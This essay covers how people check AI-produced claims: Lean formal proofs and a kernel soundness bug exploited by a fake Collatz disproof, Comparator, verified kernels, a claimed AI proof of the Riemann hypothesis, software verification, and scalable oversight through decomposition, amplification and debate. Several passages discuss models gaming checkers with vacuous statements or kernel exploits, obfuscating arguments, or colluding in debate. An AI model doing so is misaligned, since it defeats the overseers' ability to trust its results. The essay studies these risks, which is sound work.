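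In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the steps. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. An AI model may have found the proof by guesswork, and the software that turned its ideas into formal steps may be full of bugs, but a kernel that works properly will still reject any step that breaks the rules. The person checking the claim therefore doesn't need to understand the proof, but does need to understand the statement and have reason to trust the axioms and the kernel.

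Lean has three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the axiom of choice picks a member from any collection that isn't empty. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results showing that Lean's rules are free of contradiction exactly when standard set theory, extended with the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist, is too. Someone who accepts that extended theory has no extra reason to worry about Lean's rules, although the program that applies them could still have a bug.

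If the checker rejects a proof, the claim may still be true, because the model may have failed to find a valid proof. The claim stays unresolved until somebody proves either it or its opposite.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, thinks people should ask four questions before they take Lean's acceptance of some code as a reason to believe a theorem. He lists them in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. The first is whether the formal statement, which software engineers call the specification, means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

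Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard gives a Lean version that is false, though it looks right at first glance. In it, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Ruling out only the case where a, b and c are all 0 would not fix it, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A correct version has to require that a, b and c are each greater than 0.

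Lean compiles the faulty statement because a false statement can still be well formed. No proof of it would compile, though, so anyone who tries to prove it should discover the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author means to require that a × b × c is greater than 0 but types "less than". No natural numbers meet that condition, so the theorem no longer applies to any numbers. It is still true and has a very short proof, which the kernel will rightly accept. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, and training rewards it whenever the kernel accepts the proof, training will favor statements like this one. It is safer for a person to write the statement, or at least to read it closely.

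That can be a lot of reading. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the theorem that lists all finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. By Buzzard's count, about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit into no family. An expert reading one line a minute would need about 93 hours to get through them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

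He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out some mistakes. If a wrong definition had dropped a sporadic group from the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker but still true, so a proof would not expose the error.

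How much work it takes to read a formal statement depends on which definitions already exist. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has definitions that human experts have checked, and a statement that uses only those is quick to read. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs concepts that Mathlib lacks, so a recent attempt just to state it took more than 10,000 additional lines.

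Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the main claim. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models, which it says spent an average of three hours on each result. Lean code came with 290 of the papers. In about 38 of those (13 percent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so at most about 252 of the 722 papers (35 percent) can have a formal proof of their main theorem. One paper, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the formal proofs were unfinished. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

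Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar result from a small website that applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files prove. AI agents found these by comparing each page with the formal statement. They also reported twenty lesser discrepancies. In most of these, the page describes a result about a formal model as if it were about the real thing.

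### Does the code compile?

When Lean code compiles, Lean has processed every file and its kernel has accepted the proofs. Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat this step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Checking a formal proof may mainly require computing power.

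Whether a proof compiles also depends on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped compiling under newer releases, and only one of its 25 sets of instructions specified which release to use. An old proof that no longer compiles may still be correct, but somebody has to repair it or find the right release before the kernel can check it.

### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

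Code can compile and still not prove the theorem that a reader sees in it. Lean has a placeholder, the word "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof and produces only a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes what was to be proved, or import a library in which a familiar symbol has an unusual meaning. According to Lean's reference manual, the basic check protects against unfinished proofs and honest bugs, but relies on imported libraries being written honestly. It is reasonable to expect that honesty from colleagues, but much less so from a model that training has rewarded for getting past the check.

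Lean's package index includes a tool called Comparator for checking a model's proofs. A person writes the theorem statement in one file and leaves the proof blank. The model supplies another file with the proof. Comparator checks that the theorem in the model's file is the same as the one in the person's file, and that its proof uses only axioms on a permitted list, normally the three standard ones. The person then has to understand only their own file and the libraries it uses, however long and strange the model's file is.

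### Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard's remaining question became pressing on July 25, 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Lean kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did Nanoda, an independently written checker.

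The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces it to a gap in how the kernel handled certain definitions. If a definition took an argument but never used it, the kernel could fail to check that argument. An attacker could hide an illegal expression there and use it to prove False, the statement that is false by definition. Everything follows from False, so the kernel could have accepted a proof of any theorem. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the exploit worked even under Comparator, which relies on the kernel to check the proof itself.

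Nanoda had a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar's proof used both bugs, with an expression that the kernel never checked and that the outdated copy of Nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report on Nanoda. Several checkers are useful only if they make different mistakes, and a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied the design of that part.

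In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, objects that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that the spare has broken down too. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found other programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that Nanoda caught all of them. Those mistakes were found in a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right about published false proofs. But the search shows that a second checker can stop an attacker from exploiting mistakes in the kernel.

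Lean's developers responded by proving things about the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checks it, so the guarantee is partly circular. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to share a bug. A single command now runs a proof through the official kernel and four others.

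Nobody seems to have caught a model cheating in this way of its own accord. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. The size of proof libraries is a more immediate problem. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But people are now proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers won't scale to them.

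### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. If true, it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below any given size can differ from the number mathematicians expect. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that on November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude. The claimed proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper.

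People needed to read very little of this. Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. The numbers −2(n + 1) are the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The list correctly begins at −2 because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the same convention causes the error in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point.

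The Lean and Mathlib communities had gone through Buzzard's questions within a day. They announced on the Lean community blog, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that they had full confidence in the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) documents many of the checks in detail.

| Question | What people found |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match the claim? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
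| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files compile without errors, and dozens of people reproduced the result |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's, and the proof uses only the three standard axioms |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | The official kernel and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted it |

Nanoda took under 28 minutes to check the proof on a large machine, and con-leche took a little over three minutes. A person who spent one minute on each line, eight hours every day, would need about 97 years. The versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean at the time neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. This was a failure of completeness rather than soundness, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

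Alpöge had written that a paper would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and put the real length at about 60,000 pages, most of which he suspected was unnecessary.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Some people think that a proof nobody understands does not serve its purpose.

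The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made an early version of this objection in 1979, when they attacked the idea of proving programs correct. They observed that mathematicians' proofs often contain mistakes, and that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Other people read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors. They argued that formal proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so these proofs never go through this process and don't deserve the same trust.

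But people need that social process largely because they skip steps and misread them, and a working kernel does neither. The Riemann proof also went through a social process. Dozens of people compiled it, several had written checkers to run it through, and experts had vetted the definition of the hypothesis long before. They examined the tools and the statement instead of the argument. DeMillo and Lipton's objection still applies where nobody has done that work, as with the definitions behind Axiom's list of finite simple groups. Reading a proof is one way to notice that it proves the wrong thing, and nobody can do that when the proof is too long to read.

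De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible, and shareable among mathematicians. Readers of such a proof have a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check the proof themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that people have verified in Lean, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority, since he hasn't convinced himself by studying them.

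How much a checker must rely on authority depends on what they can do themselves. Someone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof without taking Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for anything. They still rely on the kernel's programmers, the hardware, and the experts who vetted Mathlib. That is a good deal of trust, but it is trust in tools that people have used on thousands of other proofs. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already trust one another for results outside their own fields. Cole's audience in 1903 could verify his factors of 2^67 − 1 without learning why it has those factors.

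A formal proof with the right statement is therefore enough to decide whether to accept a claim. Understanding the proof matters for later work, such as simplifying the argument or seeing which other problems its ideas might solve. Nesterov draws a parallel with neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess, which show that a computer can have a winning strategy even though nobody can explain their play from the numbers inside them. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on proving a result first and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing a proof and finding the right one to replace the first.

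A formal proof can come with a written explanation, but the kernel checks only the formal proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When a model translates a written argument into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it, so a gap in the written version may remain. The theorem can be true and properly proved even though the explanation people read is wrong.

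Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result is about arbitrary texts, whereas a checker usually has to interpret just one statement and can ask the author what it means.

### Proofs about software

The dispute between Paul Christiano and John Wentworth left open how to certify that a program has no security holes. A formal proof can certify this if someone can precisely define a security hole.

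Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports an attempt to do this for existing software. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take years of expert effort. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, for example.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of more or less random inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can't show that none are left. Even at a billion inputs a second, trying every eight-byte input would take about 585 years. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into specifications that require the program to finish normally on every input up to a certain size. The people who wrote the tests had already decided how to call each library, which is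 much of the work of writing a specification.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs come to about 180 million lines for Rocq, another proof assistant. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 for each instruction. Some claims were false. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that lets certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Some programs had to be repaired before Claude could prove anything about them.

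EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantee. It covers the 239 places where the tests call into the libraries, but not functions that no test reaches. Inputs must be smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running in a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. Compiling the same code for an ordinary laptop's chip produces a different program, which the proofs don't cover. The test programs also do only one thing at a time, so the proofs don't rule out bugs that appear when several parts of a program run at once.

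The property is also narrow. A program meets the specification if it exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library that decoded every photograph as a blank square could pass. To rule that out, somebody must specify the correct output. Claude proved something of this kind about the Linux kernel's code for handling zlib, a compressed data format. A public standard defines the format, so the specification had an agreed source.

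Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and modeling the system. Their employer sells this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the results from the 123 libraries support it. Claude could produce enormous proofs where a test or a public standard already defined what the software should do, but most of what people want from software has neither.

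### Claims with no adequate formal statement

Memory errors are unusually well suited to proof because what counts as one is the same in every program. What counts as a logic bug depends on the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a piece of software should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer use a one-time voucher twice. This bug causes no crash or wrong calculation, so it wouldn't prevent a proof that the program never crashes. A proof can only cover rules that somebody has written down, such as the rule that each voucher works once. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to look for logic bugs, and the simplest worked best, but a search like this can't show that a program has none.

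The claim "This program is safe to run" has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Parts of it can be stated precisely, for instance that the program never writes outside its own folder. But the whole claim also covers anything else the owner would object to, and the owner could not list all of that in advance.

Other claims are hard to formalize because they are about the world. If a model says that a patient has pneumonia and recommends a dose of an antibiotic, a formal proof could show that the dose follows from the patient's weight and a published formula, or even that the diagnosis follows from a set of probabilities and test results. But the proof would assume that the probabilities and results are correct, so a kernel would accept it even if somebody had mixed up the blood samples. Whether they are right for this patient is a medical question that the proof doesn't settle.

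## Splitting a claim into parts the checker can judge

Most claims can't go to a proof assistant, because nobody can write down exactly what they mean. Many are also too big for one person to judge in one go. A checker can still split such a claim into smaller claims until each is small enough to judge directly. AI safety researchers call this decomposition, and it goes as follows:

1. State the claim.
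2. List subclaims that together imply it.
3. Split any subclaim that is still too hard, and repeat until the checker can judge every remaining part.
4. Judge those parts and combine the verdicts. A claim passes if all of its subclaims hold and they really do imply it.

If a part is false, this argument for the claim fails, though the claim may still be true for another reason. If the checker can't settle a part, the claim stays unresolved too.

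### Taking a code change apart

Suppose a model adds a page to an online shop where customers can download their invoices, and claims that the change is safe to release. The checker can read code but doesn't know the shop's software well. The claim might split like this:

- Nobody can use the page to see another customer's invoice.
  - The new code sends out invoices in only one place, line 41.
  - Line 41 runs only if the invoice belongs to the person asking for it.
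    - Line 38 compares the customer number on the invoice with a second number, and line 39 stops the program if they differ.
    - No route to line 41 skips those two lines.
    - The second number comes from the login record. (If it came from the web address, a visitor could type in someone else's.)
    - Line 41 sends the same invoice that line 38 looked at.
- The page cannot change or delete data.
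  - The new code contains three database commands, and all of them only read.
- The rest of the shop still works.
  - The change alters one existing function, which formats dates.
  - Six other pages use that function, and each still shows the same dates as before.

The checker can settle each of the smallest parts by reading a few lines or running a test. But it is also a claim that these three subclaims together imply the change is safe, and here that claim is false. If each invoice takes the server two seconds to produce, a visitor who requests ten thousand of them could take the shop offline, even though all three subclaims hold. The checker can add a fourth subclaim about limits on requests, but nothing in the tree shows that no others are missing. Splitting has moved the open-ended part of the question into the first step, where someone still has to judge whether the list of subclaims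 is complete.

### Training models on the pieces

Much of the early research on decomposition aimed to train models on tasks that no person can evaluate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method starts with a person and an untrained model that answers at random.

1. The person receives a question and asks the model a subquestion that would help to answer it.
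2. After several subquestions, the person combines the model's replies into an answer to the original question.
3. The model trains to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
4. The person starts again with the improved model.

At first, the model's replies are useless, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer alone. The person can then use the model's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer too. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person asks questions and combines the answers, and this second model produces the training examples.

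One test task was to work out where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. For 32 shuffles, the method splits the question into where the item is after 16 and where an item starting there would be after 16 more. A model that can handle 16 shuffles therefore supplies the training answers for 32.

The model learned this and four similar tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program took the place of the person. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

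Training also discards the tree of subanswers. The finished model answers in one step and may have found its own method, so a checker has no subanswers to inspect and would have to trust the training process or ask for a new decomposition.

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how highly they would rate a piece of work, and another model then trains to get high predicted ratings. In recursive reward modeling, a user first trains an assistant this way on a task they can judge unaided. The assistant then helps them judge a second model's work on a harder task, the second model helps them judge a third model's work, and so on.

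Leike and colleagues give writing a fantasy novel as an example of a harder task. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each assistant's task has to be easier than writing the novel. The list of tasks also has to be complete, because training may worsen any quality that nobody assesses. If no assistant looks for plagiarism, the model could earn high ratings by copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to split the evaluation and another look for omissions. They left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow or shrink along the chain.

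### How errors add up

Suppose a claim has 100 parts and the checker has a 1 percent chance of misjudging each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 verdicts are right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the checker's error rate on each part would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

When a single failed part is enough to reject a claim, the checker's mistakes mostly cause true claims to be rejected. A checker who wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound parts will reject 63 percent of true claims with 100 parts. If the checker also misses 1 percent of flaws, a false claim with one flawed part will be accepted only about 0.4 percent of the time, because the checker has to miss the flaw and also pass the other 99 parts. But that assumes the flaw is in a part of average difficulty. Someone who wants to mislead the checker can put the flaw in a part that is harder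 to judge, and if the checker would miss it there half the time, the false claim will be accepted 18 percent of the time.

When a claim has too many parts to check them all, the checker can check some at random. If one of 100 parts is flawed, the checker has a 10 percent chance of finding it with ten checks and needs 90 checks for a 90 percent chance. If ten are flawed, ten checks give a 67 percent chance of finding at least one.

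Even so, working in steps can be more accurate than answering all at once. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. When the model worked step by step, it solved 66 percent of problems with one level of nesting, 39 percent with two and 17 percent with three. When it answered directly, it solved 15, 4 and 2 percent.

Using several checkers can correct errors that they make independently. If three checkers judge every part and the majority decides, an error rate of 1 percent falls to 0.03 percent, and the chance that all 100 verdicts are right rises from 37 to 97 percent. But if half of the original errors are on parts that fool every checker with the same training, the chance rises only to about 60 percent. Voting increases the error rate on parts that each checker is more likely than not to get wrong. If three independent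 checkers are each wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 65 percent of the time.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano imagines a group of copies of himself, each of which feels an urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. Even a large group is very unlikely to contain two such copies on the same day, so the others can outvote the bad one. Voting helps only with lapses that happen by chance. Adding checkers also can't fix a bad split, since a hundred programmers could confirm every part of the invoice tree without thinking about the overloaded server.

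### Trials with people

Ought, a nonprofit research lab, ran many of the early trials of what it called factored cognition, solving a problem through many small, separate pieces of thinking. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each. Ought (2018) described these as exploratory and not as substantial evidence for or against the idea. In another trial, people took short turns at a math problem and passed their notes to the next person. The groups struggled, but the organizer commented in *Solving math problems by relay* that it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

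Ought (2020) later tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can jointly tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotes, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotes that undermined the case. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and a claim passed only if every step did. Ought analyzed 2,722 judgments of arguments about 49 reviews.

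Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotes, the combined verdicts accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results. Choosing a rule in the same way for judges who saw only the claim gives 55 percent. Under a different rule, the judges accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. That is 57 percent accuracy, not much better than the 51 percent they would get by rejecting every claim.

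In eight of those nine false acceptances, judges did not notice that some evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotes, taken from a review, called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Other remarks in the review made this clear, such as a mention that one character had graduated from college, but they were hard to fit into a short rebuttal quote. Someone who read the whole page would probably have judged the claim correctly.

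Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried decomposition on a much longer task, summarizing novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 to do this although it could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarized the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just read, so they didn't have to read the whole book, which would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

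For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 percent got a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single stage, because mistakes carried over from each stage to the next.

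Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that it was for marriage. A person who judged the summary against that passage alone could easily have approved it. But the tree lets a reader trace a doubtful statement back to the section it came from. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method to summarize one, but it could still help someone check a summary of a book they haven't read.

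### Building up evidence for scientific claims

In a more recent trial, AI agents did the checking. For *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 718 one-sentence claims in molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy, and used five expert-maintained databases as ground truth. One true claim is that TOI-2267 d is a planet orbiting the star TOI-2267 B.

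The agent ProClaim can split a claim into subclaims. It searches the literature, extracts relevant facts, and records where each fact came from and whether it supports the claim. A separate judge reads the record and decides whether the agent should keep searching. The agent then gives its verdict, which may be "uncertain". ProClaim agreed with the databases on 73 percent of the claims, while the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex each agreed on 68 percent. ProClaim did worst in nuclear physics, where it agreed on 52 percent and answered "uncertain" on 36 percent.

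On a sample of 200 claims, ProClaim scored 77 percent. Another agent had the same kind of subclaims and the same search tools, but it kept the papers in its working context instead of in a separate record. It scored 60 percent, or 63 percent when it also received extracted facts. Both agents had subclaims, so subclaims alone don't explain ProClaim's lead, and the comparison doesn't show how much the splitting helps.

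A checker who combines verdicts on subclaims can wrongly reject a true claim by counting unresolved parts as false. A model made the same kind of mistake when Ai and colleagues gave it five abstracts from a single search for each of 406 biology claims. It agreed with the databases on only 52 percent of the claims and rejected too many true ones, partly because it treated a lack of support as a refutation.

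### Knowledge that does not divide

The main objection to decomposition is that some knowledge doesn't divide into parts that a novice can judge. Even if each line of a short proof in advanced number theory goes to a different person, a single line may use a term that takes months to learn. Splitting up the term's definition leads to other unfamiliar terms. Eventually each person has read one page of a textbook, but judging the line takes someone who knows how the pages fit together.

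Parts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose one function in the online shop saves whatever a customer types as their name, and another displays saved names on a page. Two checkers, each reviewing one function, could reasonably approve both. But if neither function filters the text, a customer can enter code as their name, and it will run in the browser of anyone who views the page. Wu and colleagues face a similar difficulty with novels, where a growing resentment may run through the whole book in details that are each too small for a chapter summary.

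Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do even 10 percent better than one, the model can learn from their combined answer. They add that organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies of a model wouldn't have. This is a good answer to the worry that splitting wastes effort, but it is less convincing where every split loses the information that matters. Organizations also usually give specialized work to people who already have the training.

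According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), splitting a claim can be useful even when some parts are judgment calls on which experts disagree, as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. For example, experts might disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about whether a new model is scheming. But uncertainty about different parts is often correlated, which makes the verdicts hard to combine. If ten experiments used the same test model and it behaves unlike the new one, all ten may mislead in the same direction, and a checker who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

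Another approach is to give the parts to different experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that no single expert can verify in full, and proposes learning from weaker signals, such as an expert ruling out one wrong answer. This could help with a claim that spans medicine and statistics, but someone still has to judge how the experts' verdicts fit together.

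The trials so far don't settle the dispute. The more detailed arguments in Ought's film-review experiment averaged about four steps, so they provide little evidence about trees with thousands of steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for training models with feedback on each step comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a step often has a right answer that someone can check. Steps in open-ended work often have no such answer.

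These replies also assume that whoever splits the claim wants the checker to succeed. A dishonest model can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that even an opponent who knows there is a flaw can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve this problem by changing the rules of debate.

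## Setting up a debate between two models

When a claim is split into parts, the checker has to judge every part or a random sample, and trust whoever split it. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for finding the part that fails. The two models argue before a weaker judge, and only one can win.

### The rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Researchers usually call the two models Alice and Bob. In the simplest version:

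1. Both models see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains whatever the loser loses.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it's warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure about Bali after Bob's first answer and about Alaska after Alice's reply, each time while missing a relevant fact. So the debate continues, even if the judge feels ready to decide, until one of the models has nothing left to say that it predicts would change the judge's mind.

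The fifth rule keeps the models opposed. If both were rewarded for an honest debate, they could agree on a consistent false story and both get the reward, because the judge has no independent way to recognize honesty.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues think this should be tested in each setting. Where it holds, they hope models trained to debate copies of themselves will learn that the best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. A trained model can then answer questions without holding a debate each time.

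### Why one branch is enough

The full case for an answer is a tree of claims and subclaims, like the one for the online shop's invoice page. A debate follows only one path through it. If an argument needs all of its parts, Bob only has to show that one of them fails, so the judge can ignore the rest. In the invoice example, he could challenge just the check on customer numbers, or point out that nobody had considered an overloaded server.

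Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a single game between two strong players is good evidence about which side had the better position, and a novice can count the score at the end. A game between weak players is much poorer evidence, so the comparison also shows that debate requires strong debaters.

An argument that looks like one long chain can become a tree too, because the debaters can keep cutting it in half. Suppose Alice says that there are 173 primes among the whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Her argument has 1,024 steps, one for each number, and a single flaw: she counted 899, which is 29 × 31. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob disputes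 that half, Alice splits it again, and so on:

| Halving | Numbers in dispute | Alice's count of primes | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 896 to 959 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 896 to 927 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 896 to 911 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 896 to 903 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 896 to 899 | 1 | 0 |
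| 9 | 898 and 899 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 899 | 1 | 0 |

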